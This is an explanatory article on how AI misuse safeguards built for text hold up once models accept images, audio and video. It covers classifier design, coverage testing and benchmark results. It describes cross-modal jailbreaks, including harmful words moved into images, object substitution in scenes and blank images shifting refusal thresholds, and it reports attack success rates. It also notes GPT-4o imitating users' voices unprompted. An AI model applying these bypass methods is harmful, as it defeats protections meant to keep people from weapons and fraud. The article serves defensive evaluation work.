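# Misuse safeguards built for text when AI models gain images, audio and video

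## How text safeguards work, and what images and sound change

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to keep people from using their models to do serious harm, such as making a weapon, cloning a stranger's voice for fraud or producing images of child abuse. Developers built most of these safeguards when models accepted and produced only text. Many models now also accept images, audio or video, and some produce them. Engineers call each of these forms of content a modality. A text safeguard, which is one trained or designed on text alone, can miss a request that arrives as a photograph of a handwritten note, and it cannot check an answer that is a picture. A team that adds a modality therefore has to find out which of its safeguards still work and which it must rebuild.

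### One request, layer by layer

In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put a new set of safeguards around Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in some detail how these safeguards handle requests such as a typed request for help growing a dangerous pathogen. At first, the filters in the set covered only biological weapons.

The oldest layer, refusal training, is inside the model. Developers continue a model's training with examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests, until the model declines them without outside help. According to Anthropic, this was part of the baseline protection of earlier Claude models. Its weakness is the jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request so that the model answers anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran thousands of jailbreak attempts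 about chemical weapons against a Claude model that had only refusal training. The model blocked 14 percent of them. That is a low rate, even for a hard test that excluded attempts that had failed on a model without safety training.

The remaining real-time protection comes from classifiers, separate models that judge whether an input or output breaks a policy so that the system can block or flag it. At the prompt layer, a classifier checks the request before the main model generates anything. This check runs before the model's own refusal, although developers added it later. It should block a plainly worded request about a pathogen. Sharma and colleagues also trained their prompt classifier to block messages that set up a private code between user and model, since an answer in code could pass the next check undetected.

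That next check is the output layer, where a classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it (a token is a word or part of a word). The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a set limit. With both classifiers in place, the share of blocked attempts in the chemical-weapons test rose from 14 to 95 percent. The team also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, on a different sample taken from attacks by human testers. The rate was about 16 percent for a model with no safety training, 14 percent after refusal training, 2 percent with a prompt classifier added and 0.5 percent with an output classifier as well. The starting rate is probably low because testers had softened their questions to slip past the filters, so the drops between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves. The testing also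 revealed an implementation error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Checking the prompt and answer separately leaves a gap. An attacker can have the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looks harmless when checked without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with its prompt. Testers found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand queries in the new design, about half the rate of 0.019 for the older pair of separate classifiers. In the final version, a probe (a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity) screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This also keeps running costs down.

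When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic added broader classifiers that do this in its apps for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from June 2026, with a weaker Claude model as the fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes this arrangement alongside the older blocking classifiers, which the company has kept on all its recent frontier models.

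Some harmful requests will get through these safeguards, so Anthropic also reviews stored conversations afterwards, within limits set by privacy and data retention. The review can use slower, stronger classifiers because no user is waiting for the result. It comes too late to stop the answers it examines, but it can uncover jailbreaks that people are using and show how often the live filters block harmless users.

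The last layer acts on the account. Anthropic bans users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, and also for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total includes bans for all of these reasons, so it doesn't measure the number of dangerous requests.

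### Why a capability threshold calls for filters

Anthropic first used filters this strong with Opus 4 because of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The threshold, CBRN-3, applies to a model that could substantially help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. The company's 2026 policy has a similar threshold called CB-1, and Anthropic treats Fable 5's underlying model as having reached it.

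Developers add filters once a model reaches the threshold because of the kind of help an attacker would need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works once is of little use to that person. A universal jailbreak is much more useful, because it works on nearly every question in a field and so amounts to having the model with no safeguards. Many universal jailbreaks are public, and they get around the refusals of most models. A developer can accept this while its model knows too little to help a novice build a weapon. Once the model may know enough, the developer needs a second barrier that does not fail whenever refusal training does.

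In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 testers got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got all eight answers, after about 50 hours of work on average. Sharma and colleagues also offered a simple model of a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. The true protection is likely to be weaker, because the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could retry a failed step.

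Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can yet give a well-founded numerical estimate of the risk, and that its safeguards are less effective when a small amount of help would be enough to cause harm.

### Training a classifier from a written policy

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it generates their training data from written rules, or a constitution. For Opus 4, the rules sorted uses of the model into prohibited uses, uses that relate to the threat but could be permissible, and clearly permissible uses. In the chemical-weapons version by Sharma and colleagues, purifying restricted chemicals counts as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The training data must include harmless examples because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones tends to treat the whole subject as forbidden.

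The training data come from language models. A model without refusal training writes prompts for every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals from the answers. Software then creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. The team also mixes in many harmless queries.

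For the prompt classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to give a verdict on the whole input. The output classifier has a harder job, because it must decide before the answer is complete. At each token t it produces a score s_t between 0 and 1, and training pushes every score towards the label y of the full answer, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

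L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t), where p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) grows as the prediction p_t moves away from the label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the team kept, with weight λ, to steady the training. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, each score counts by itself, which makes learning stable. Later, the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system works in use, because it cannot undo cutting off an answer.

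Every example in this published method is text, and the variations change only the language. No step involves photographing a prompt or reading it aloud. The written rules would carry over to another modality almost unchanged, since purifying a restricted chemical is forbidden however the user asks about it, but the examples would not carry over as easily.

### How pictures and sound get into a model

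A language model processes vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For text, the software splits a sentence into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. A picture has no tokens to look up, so developers add an encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. A common design cuts the picture into small squares and produces one vector for each. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, has 14 rows of 14 squares and so produces 196 vectors. The model then processes these vectors and those of the typed question as one sequence.

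Models process sound in a similar way. The software first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time, and an encoder then turns short slices of the chart into vectors. For video, a model typically receives a selection of frames, sometimes with the soundtrack.

A model with a good image encoder can read a sentence in a photograph, but the sentence reaches the rest of the model as vectors and never exists as text. A classifier that accepts only text therefore checks only the typed part of the message, unless somebody adds a step that extracts the words from the image. Refusal training, by contrast, shaped the model that receives the vectors, so the model may react to a photographed sentence just as it does to a typed one. There is some reason to doubt this, because when Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour away with examples of successful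 attacks, the effect did not reliably spread even from ordinary text to computer code.

Developers can build a talking assistant in two ways. In one, speech recognition transcribes what the user says, a text model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. Text safeguards need little change in this design because both the request and the reply exist as text. Transcription loses the tone of voice, the background noise and most clues about who is speaking. The synthesiser can also keep to one voice, whatever the user asks for.

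The alternative is a native speech model, which takes in and produces sound directly. An early example was GPT-4o, a single neural network that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. To use a text classifier with such a model, the developer has to make a transcript separately, as OpenAI did for both the user's speech and the model's. The model can also produce a much wider range of sounds than a fixed synthesiser. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o started imitating the user's voice without being asked.

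### Three kinds of hazard

Some harmful images and audio contain the same words a user could have typed. For example, a user can write a forbidden question on paper and photograph it, or say it aloud. This is the simplest cross-modal jailbreak, the term for any attempt to get a harmful answer by moving all or part of a request out of text into another modality. The testers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers tried text inside images, among many other methods. Accurately converting the words back into text deals with most of this hazard, because the existing classifiers can then check them.

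Combined harm, in which each part of a request is harmless alone but the parts are harmful together, is harder to handle. For example, a user might upload a photo and ask for a greeting card to a colleague with the line "This made me think of your perfume." The line is a compliment under a photo of roses but an insult under a photo of a skunk, even though neither the skunk photo nor the sentence is objectionable by itself. Separate classifiers for the text and the picture would therefore pass both. The remedy, like the one Cunningham and colleagues found for coded answers, is to judge the parts together, but it works only if the classifier has access to the picture or to a description that mentions the skunk.

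The third hazard is content whose harm is in the image or sound itself. If a model says "good morning" in a perfect copy of a neighbour's voice, no text classifier will find anything wrong with the transcript. A realistic photo of snow on a beach that has never had any is a similar case, because the false claim is in the picture. OpenAI addressed the problem in GPT-4o with a separate classifier that checks the generated speech and stops it when the voice departs from the approved one.

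Uploads can also contain child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching the digital fingerprints of files against those of known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet on record.

The hazards a team faces depend on its model's inputs and outputs. Claude Fable 5 can interpret charts and screenshots but outputs only text, so its makers need to deal with cloned voices and faked photos only when users upload them. With a native speech model, all three hazards can arise in both inputs and outputs.

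### Recall, precision and over-refusal

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests break the policy, and a classifier raises 140 alarms, 90 of them correct. Its recall, the share of violating items it catches, is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 140, or 64 percent. The other 50 alarms are over-refusals, in which the system declines or blocks something the policy allows. They affect about 0.5 percent of the 9,900 permitted requests.

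Precision depends on how rare violations are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests break the policy and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it correctly flags 9 requests and wrongly flags about 50, so precision falls to 15 percent. Requests for help with biological weapons are far rarer than that. For this reason, developers often report the share of all traffic that a filter refuses, which is close to the over-refusal rate when nearly all users are harmless. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave their human testers refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate, and the system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05 percent of traffic.

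Developers choose how readily a classifier raises an alarm, and a setting that catches more misuse also blocks more harmless requests. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic was much stricter with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology blocked, so people who wanted help with their lab results got the weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent.

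Recall and precision can also be used to measure classifiers for other media. In OpenAI's tests in English, the voice classifier for GPT-4o had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice, and a precision of 0.96, meaning about 4 in 100 alarms were false.

A recall figure applies only to the kind of material tested. Suppose 40 of the 100 violating requests in the first example arrive as photographs of text, which the classifier cannot read. It still catches 90 percent of the 60 typed requests, or 54, so its overall recall falls to 54 percent. A test with only typed requests would still show 90 percent.

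## Testing which text safeguards still work after a modality is added

Before a team tests its safeguards on a new modality, it can work out from the system's design which of them receive the new content.

### A coverage table

The table below covers a hypothetical text model whose next version will accept images and speech and will answer aloud as a native speech model. The rows are its existing safeguards, and the columns are its new inputs and outputs. Each input or output gets two columns, one for the words and one for everything else, because a safeguard can often handle the words and miss the rest.

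| Existing safeguard | Image in: words | Image in: everything else | Speech in: words | Speech in: voice, tone, background | Speech out: words | Speech out: voice, other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | cannot read this |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | works unchanged? | cannot read this |
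| Text classifiers at the prompt and output layers | works after conversion to text | cannot read this | works after conversion to text | cannot read this | works after conversion to text | cannot read this |
| Later review by text classifiers | works after conversion to text | cannot read this | works after conversion to text | cannot read this | works after conversion to text | cannot read this |
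| Account bans | works unchanged | works unchanged | works unchanged | works unchanged | works unchanged | works unchanged |

A question mark means the team is assuming something it has not yet tested. Refusal training and the probe get question marks because both work inside the model that receives the picture or sound. But text training gives no reason to expect a model to avoid faults in how its answers sound, such as GPT-4o's occasional copying of a user's voice. Bans work in every column because they act on the account, but another safeguard has to detect the violation first.

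Typed answers have no column because they are not a new type of output. The text classifier at the output layer still checks them when the question came as a photograph, so the system has a filter even if the prompt classifier can't read the image. That text classifier can't check a spoken answer unless the developer transcribes it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) includes an early inventory of which safeguards still worked in the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The new model refused forbidden typed requests as reliably as the text-only one. OpenAI kept using its text classifiers to monitor typed inputs and outputs, and it detected explicit uploads with a method it already used for DALL·E, its image generator. The team could then work on risks that these safeguards didn't cover, such as those from pictures of people, images containing text, and images and text that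 are harmful in combination.

### Converting a text test

The easiest way to test the cells with question marks is to reuse existing text tests. The team converts each typed request into the new medium and gives the model both versions. It can convert the whole request, for example into a screenshot or a recording, or only the words that make the request harmful. The team should also run the typed version on the old model, because the training that adds a modality may change how the model handles plain text.

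The test set also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful recordings alone. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals in audio models, pairs each harmful spoken request with a safe one in nearly the same words, which makes it easy to see whether the model is reacting to the meaning or to a few alarming words.

Next, the team has to check that the conversion kept the meaning. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms. To check written and spoken words, they ran text or speech recognition and looked for an exact match with the original. About 98 percent of the typed images and plain recordings matched at once, and they corrected the rest. For generated pictures, two AI models agreed that the intended content appeared in only 81 percent of images and 74 percent of videos on the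 first attempt. The most common fault was a missing object. After a second attempt, people still had to settle 96 of the 1,944 items.

A model can also pass a safety test because it did not understand the question. Pan and colleagues therefore asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it saw or heard, and counted only the inputs it had understood:

conditional attack success rate = (understood inputs with a harmful answer) / (understood inputs).

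Suppose a model correctly interprets 60 of 100 photographed requests and gives harmful answers to 15 of those 60. Its ordinary attack success rate is 15 percent, but its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it interpreted correctly, is 25 percent. The conditional rate better predicts how often the next version will give harmful answers when it interprets images more accurately.

Many tests also score refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", which works poorly for models that decline in other ways. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in wearable devices, found that some models, such as Meta's Muse Spark, tend to warn the user and suggest something safer. It counts such answers as refusals if they withhold the harmful details. The team should also record whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, as *UniSAFE* (2026) does in its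 tests of models that answer with images. A test of the whole system cannot show whether refusal training has carried over, because a filter may block requests that the model would have answered. Running the test once with the filters off and once with them on measures both the model alone and the whole system.

### Image tests

For GPT-4V, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to find out whether the old attacks would work again. It also took its GPT-4 tests on self-harm and on violent and erotic content and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill".

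The picture method was also used to make training data. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each text example of an illicit request, the team replaced them with images from the web, and human reviewers removed poor conversions. After this training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. On screenshots of a text refusal set, the model and OpenAI's separate refusal system together met the company's internal target of 100 percent.

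These results are better evidence that the added safeguards work than that the original ones still do. The 97.2 percent figure was measured after training on multimodal examples, so it does not show that text refusal training carried over on its own. The 100 percent figure includes the effect of a filter, and by then OpenAI had added a step that extracts text from images and runs its text classifier on it. Neither figure covers harmless requests.

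*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether text safeguards carry over to images unaided, using software that splits a typed request between text and an image. A language model without refusal training first shortens any prompt of more than 200 characters, because the models under test were poor at reading long text in images. Another model picks out the words that make the request harmful. The software lists those words in an image and leaves numbered placeholders in the typed text. Because the image shows written words instead of photographs, the method also works for abstract subjects that no photograph could show, such as hacking techniques.

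The team tested four open models, two versions each of LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5, on harmful requests about cyberattacks, hate speech and medicine, with harmless questions as a control. All four models understood nearly every control question when it was typed, but far fewer when it was split. When they did understand split requests, they refused harmful ones less often than when the requests were typed. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had usually refused when typed. It was small for some of the cyberattack and hate speech requests because the models had refused few of those when typed. Downer and colleagues show the gaps in charts but don't give exact figures.

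Human reviewers checked 80 of the conversions. In 75 of them, every word the software moved was harmful, but in 20 it left at least one harmful term in the typed text. A model could have reacted to those terms, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The main reason for caution is that all four models were already weak at reading text in images, and Downer and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models.

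### Speech tests

To test GPT-4o, OpenAI converted its text tests to speech with Voice Engine, a speech synthesiser, and played the recordings to the model. OpenAI then transcribed each spoken answer and scored the transcript with the same classifier it used for text. The company avoided or rewrote material that people would be unlikely to say aloud, such as equations and code.

The model behaved safely in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the speech tests. It correctly answered harmless requests in 81% of the text tests and 82% of the speech tests. OpenAI published a second comparison, broken down by type of harm, in which speech did slightly better than text. Safe behaviour was 100% in speech and 99% in text, and correct answers to harmless requests were 91% in speech and 89% in text. For illicit but non-violent requests, the scores were 97% in text and 100% in speech. On the same tests,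 OpenAI's older text model scored 99% overall for safe behaviour and 91% for harmless requests.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's refusals transferred well from text to speech, and the results support that for clearly spoken versions of known requests. But GPT-4o had also had safety training on audio, so the results don't isolate the effect of text training.

Pan and colleagues retrained MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model that accepts text, images and sound. Training on text-only examples of harmless behaviour cut its conditional attack success rate on typed requests from 16 to 6 percent. The rate also fell for other media, but stayed much higher than for typed requests, and training on image-and-text examples lowered it further. For images of text with a typed instruction, the rate fell from 62 percent to 40 with text-only training and to 14 with image-and-text training. For speech with a typed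 instruction, it fell from 50 percent to 27 and 17, and for all three media together, from 61 percent to 40 and 25. In this model, text refusal training carried over to other media, but much less than a team would need.

### The same requests in several media

Newer benchmarks give several models the same requests in several forms. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented 200 harmful requests as text, images of text, synthesised speech, and videos combining the images and speech. The four models that accepted all these media refused 90 to 99 percent of the requests in every form. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepts only text and images, refused 93 percent of the requests given as text and 96 percent of those shown as images.

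GPT-4o seemed to be the exception, with refusals falling from 96 percent for text to 71 percent for images. But none of its answers to the images fully complied with the request. The refusal rate does not count responses with no usable content, so the fall in refusals did not mean a matching rise in harmful answers. This is a good reason to report the attack success rate as well.

The Omni-SafetyBench results are less reassuring. The table shows the conditional attack success rates that Pan and colleagues found for five of the eleven models they tested.

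| Model | One medium alone | Text with one other medium | Text, sound, and an image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11% | 21% | 24% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5% | 37% | 37% |

Gemini 3 Flash did well in one benchmark and much worse in the other, likely because the teams converted their requests differently. Wang, Lin and colleagues moved the whole request into the new medium, where a model that reads or listens well can recover it. Many forms in Omni-SafetyBench combine a typed instruction with harmful content in a picture, a recording or both, so the model has to put the request together. The teams also used different requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the result of Text2VLM. A team that tests only screenshots and recordings of complete requests will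 probably overestimate its safeguards.

Results can also differ between parts of a policy, which a single average for the whole policy would hide. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran matched tests in text, in clean speech, and in speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Models generally refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92 percent for clean English speech and 83 percent for English text. But when asked to repeat, format or save a password-like secret such as an account number, Gemini 3 Pro leaked it in 24 percent of the text tests, 78 percent of the clean speech tests and 81 percent of the varied speech tests.

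Which medium is weaker also depends on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech, while Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to give more toxic answers to text, although the differences were modest. A developer therefore can't use results from somebody else's model to predict the size of the gap, or even its direction.

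### What converted tests miss

A test converted from typed text covers only what speech and images have in common with typing. The speech in these tests is usually clear and the text in the images is neatly printed, while real users have accents, bad microphones and untidy handwriting.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no difference in its safety behaviour across accents. But even a varied set of voices can lose difficult recordings when a team checks their quality. Wang, Liu and colleagues discarded clips in which speech recognition got more than 5 percent of the words wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3 percent in any variety of Chinese. The check is sensible because unintelligible clips are useless as tests, but it also removes some of the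 recordings most likely to cause trouble in use. Teams can report the losses by accent, as this one did, and replace the discarded clips with human recordings.

Noise raises the same problem. OpenAI's testers saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened with poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions. Pan and colleagues included noisy speech but adjusted the noise until software could transcribe every recording exactly. Their benchmark therefore leaves out recordings that are transcribed wrongly but that the model still understands, where a text classifier working from transcripts would be most likely to fail.

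A team can test whether tone of voice affects a safeguard by having a synthesiser speak each request in several moods. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) used neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices, and compared the rates of refusal and unsafe answers with those for plain text. Synthesised voices may be good enough for much of this testing. When three adults re-recorded some of the VoxSafeBench scripts, the average scores for safety and privacy changed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

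Tests that convert typed prompts to speech or screenshots can miss problems caused by layout. Speech cannot reproduce a typed message that depends on spacing or symbols, and a neat screenshot lacks the difficulties of a crowded diagram. Testers found that GPT-4V sometimes merged separate pieces of text that were close together in an image, and that changing the order of several images could change its answer. Requests spread over a poster or a series of photographs therefore need separate tests.

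Converted tests miss combined harm for a more basic reason, which is that they start with a harmful sentence and a case of combined harm may not contain one. Context can also make an alarming request harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for over-refusal with speech that sounds harmful on its own, played over background sounds that reveal a harmless situation such as an emergency response. A transcript would include the alarming words but not the sounds that explain them.

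Some content has no text equivalent that testers could build a test from. GPT-4V usually refused to write in support of a well-known hate group when the user named it, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising the group when testers showed it a picture of the group's symbol or members. A test set made from typed names would have missed this.

Teams have to write such tests from scratch, and VoxSafeBench shows how to design them so that teams can tell why a model fails. In one test, a child asks aloud how to drill holes in a wall. The words are harmless, but because the speaker is a child, the right response is to involve an adult. Wang, Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the voice belonged to a child, and separately gave it the request with a written note that the speaker was a child. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the child's voice 83 percent of the time and responded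 appropriately to the written note 85 percent of the time. When it heard only the spoken request, it responded appropriately just 40 percent of the time, even though the test instructions included a reminder that voices and background sounds might matter. The coverage table's question mark for refusal training under "voice, tone, background" should therefore become a "no" until further training changes the result.

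### How many prompts a test needs

The drop from 0.95 to 0.93 in OpenAI's speech test means that unsafe answers rose from 5 to 7 percent, an increase of two-fifths. A difference of that size could be due to chance, depending on the number of prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand prompts.

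Suppose a team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 0.95 and 0.93, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If it uses separate prompts for text and speech, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.93, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, the squared difference is 0.0004, and n is about 2,200. The team would need about 4,400 prompts in all.

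It can manage with far fewer if it uses the same prompts in both media. A request that is difficult in text is often difficult in speech too, and comparing the two answers to each request cancels that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the usual measure of the noise in a result, for such a comparison:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r),

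where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the results for the same prompts. If r is 0.5, the 0.1126 in the earlier calculation falls to 0.0570, and n falls to about 1,120. The team then needs 1,120 prompts, each in two forms, instead of 4,400 different ones. The correlation here is an assumption, and a small pilot test would give a better value.

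Many published comparisons are smaller than this. With 200 prompts, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's 93 percent for text and 96 percent for images has a standard error of about 2.3 points, ignoring the pairing, so it could easily be due to chance. Results for a single type of harm are often even less reliable. Even if a model refuses all of 300 harmful screenshots, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

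If each request is recorded in ten voices, the ten results are related and can't be counted as ten independent samples. In one reading test, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error. The usual remedy is to treat all versions of a request as one unit when estimating the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for rewordings of the same question.

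Before marking a safeguard as "works unchanged", a team should decide how large a drop it would accept and check that the data rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a test with too few prompts will rarely find one. Suppose the team would accept a drop of 3 points, and the paired test with 1,120 prompts finds a drop of 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. The drop is probably real and might be more than 3 points, so the team would have to test more prompts or treat the safeguard as weakened.

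## Harmful requests that arrive in images

A model that refuses a typed request may answer it when part of the request is in a picture. Researchers have offered three explanations. The image may reach the model as vectors unlike those its refusal training covered. Training the model to handle images may have weakened the refusals it learned earlier. Or the model may fail to connect the picture with the text, and so miss that the combined request is harmful. The fix depends on the cause. For example, adding images to refusal training should help if the vectors are unfamiliar, while repeating the text safety training should help if image training weakened the refusals.

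### Why a picture can weaken refusal

Downer and colleagues moved harmful words from typed requests into images, and suspected that these words reached the language model as unfamiliar vectors. Many open models combine an image encoder and a language model that developers trained separately, so the vectors for a word in an image may not match those for the same word typed as text. The team did not test this idea.

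In two open models tested in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), harmful requests to locate something in a picture produced internal activity much closer to that of harmless typed requests than harmful ones. On a scale where 0 is the average for harmless typed requests and 1 is the average for harmful typed requests, the harmful picture requests scored 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B and 0.23 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Harmless picture requests scored 0.04 and 0.15.

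The image encoder can also influence refusal directly. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that altering activity in an encoder's early layers could make a model refuse either more or less often, without any change to its language model.

Even an empty image can have an effect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. The team tested 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. For each setting it calculated

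d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of harmful requests the model refused, F is the share of harmless requests it refused, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The separation d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold c measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything.

One version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, refused 61.8 percent of the harmful requests and 20.9 percent of the harmless ones when they came as text alone, which gives a separation of 1.11 and a threshold of 0.25. With the blank image, it refused 29.3 percent of the harmful requests and 4.8 percent of the harmless ones. The separation was almost unchanged at 1.12, but the threshold rose to 1.10. This means the model distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before but refused far fewer of both.

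The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making seven more permissive and ten stricter. Photographs had much the same effect, but in most of the affected settings, neutral text of the same length did not.

The image seems to act late, when the model settles on refusing or answering. In most settings the image came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the image could not change how they processed the request itself, yet it still changed how often they refused. In MiMo-VL-7B, the image cut refusals of harmful requests from 94 to 68 percent, but refusals rose to 96 percent when the researchers kept later steps from using the image's vectors. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which the image made stricter, the researchers measured the average change that the image caused in the model's internal state just before the answer. Adding this change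 to the internal state for 100 harmless typed requests, with no image, raised refusals from 44 to 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

These results are consistent with the idea that refusal training on text leaves a model's behaviour with images partly to chance. They count against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar vectors always weaken refusal, because refusal became stricter in more settings than it became looser.

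There is less evidence that vision training damages existing refusals. Zong and colleagues, who published a safety training set called VLGuard in 2024, blamed such damage on forgetting and on harmful examples in the vision training data. They trained the LLaVA version described above with those examples filtered out, and it still refused only 62 percent of harmful typed requests. Part of that weakness may come from its original language model, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Newer models can keep strong text refusals after vision training. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97 percent of the same typed requests, and OpenAI found no loss of refusals in GPT-4V.

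In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to connect picture and text. In one of their attacks, an ordinary object replaces a dangerous one in a realistic scene, and the typed question refers to the implied object without naming it. Inside Qwen3-VL-8B, the name of the dangerous object remained a likely word in the layers that handle meaning, so the model had apparently identified the missing object. But the internal signal linked to refusal was much weaker than for openly harmful pictures. If these preliminary results hold up, the model connects the picture with the text, but too late or too weakly to trigger a refusal.

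Azulay and colleagues also saw many attacks fail because the model misunderstood the pictures, and they warn that the same attacks may work better on more capable models.

### Classes of attack and their success rates

The same team tested six recent models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. In its own attacks, the team replaced the harmful words in the typed request with neutral placeholders and used pictures to convey the missing meaning. Three AI judges scored the answers, and only a clear, usable answer to the harmful request counted as a success. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models, mostly after up to five attempts at each request. The figures in brackets are for text versions of the same attacks.

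| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text shown in an image | 46% | 4% | 10% | 10% | 49% |
| Combined harm: object replaced in a scene | 4% (8%) | 12% (17%) | 52% (59%) | 46% (19%) | 36% (30%) |
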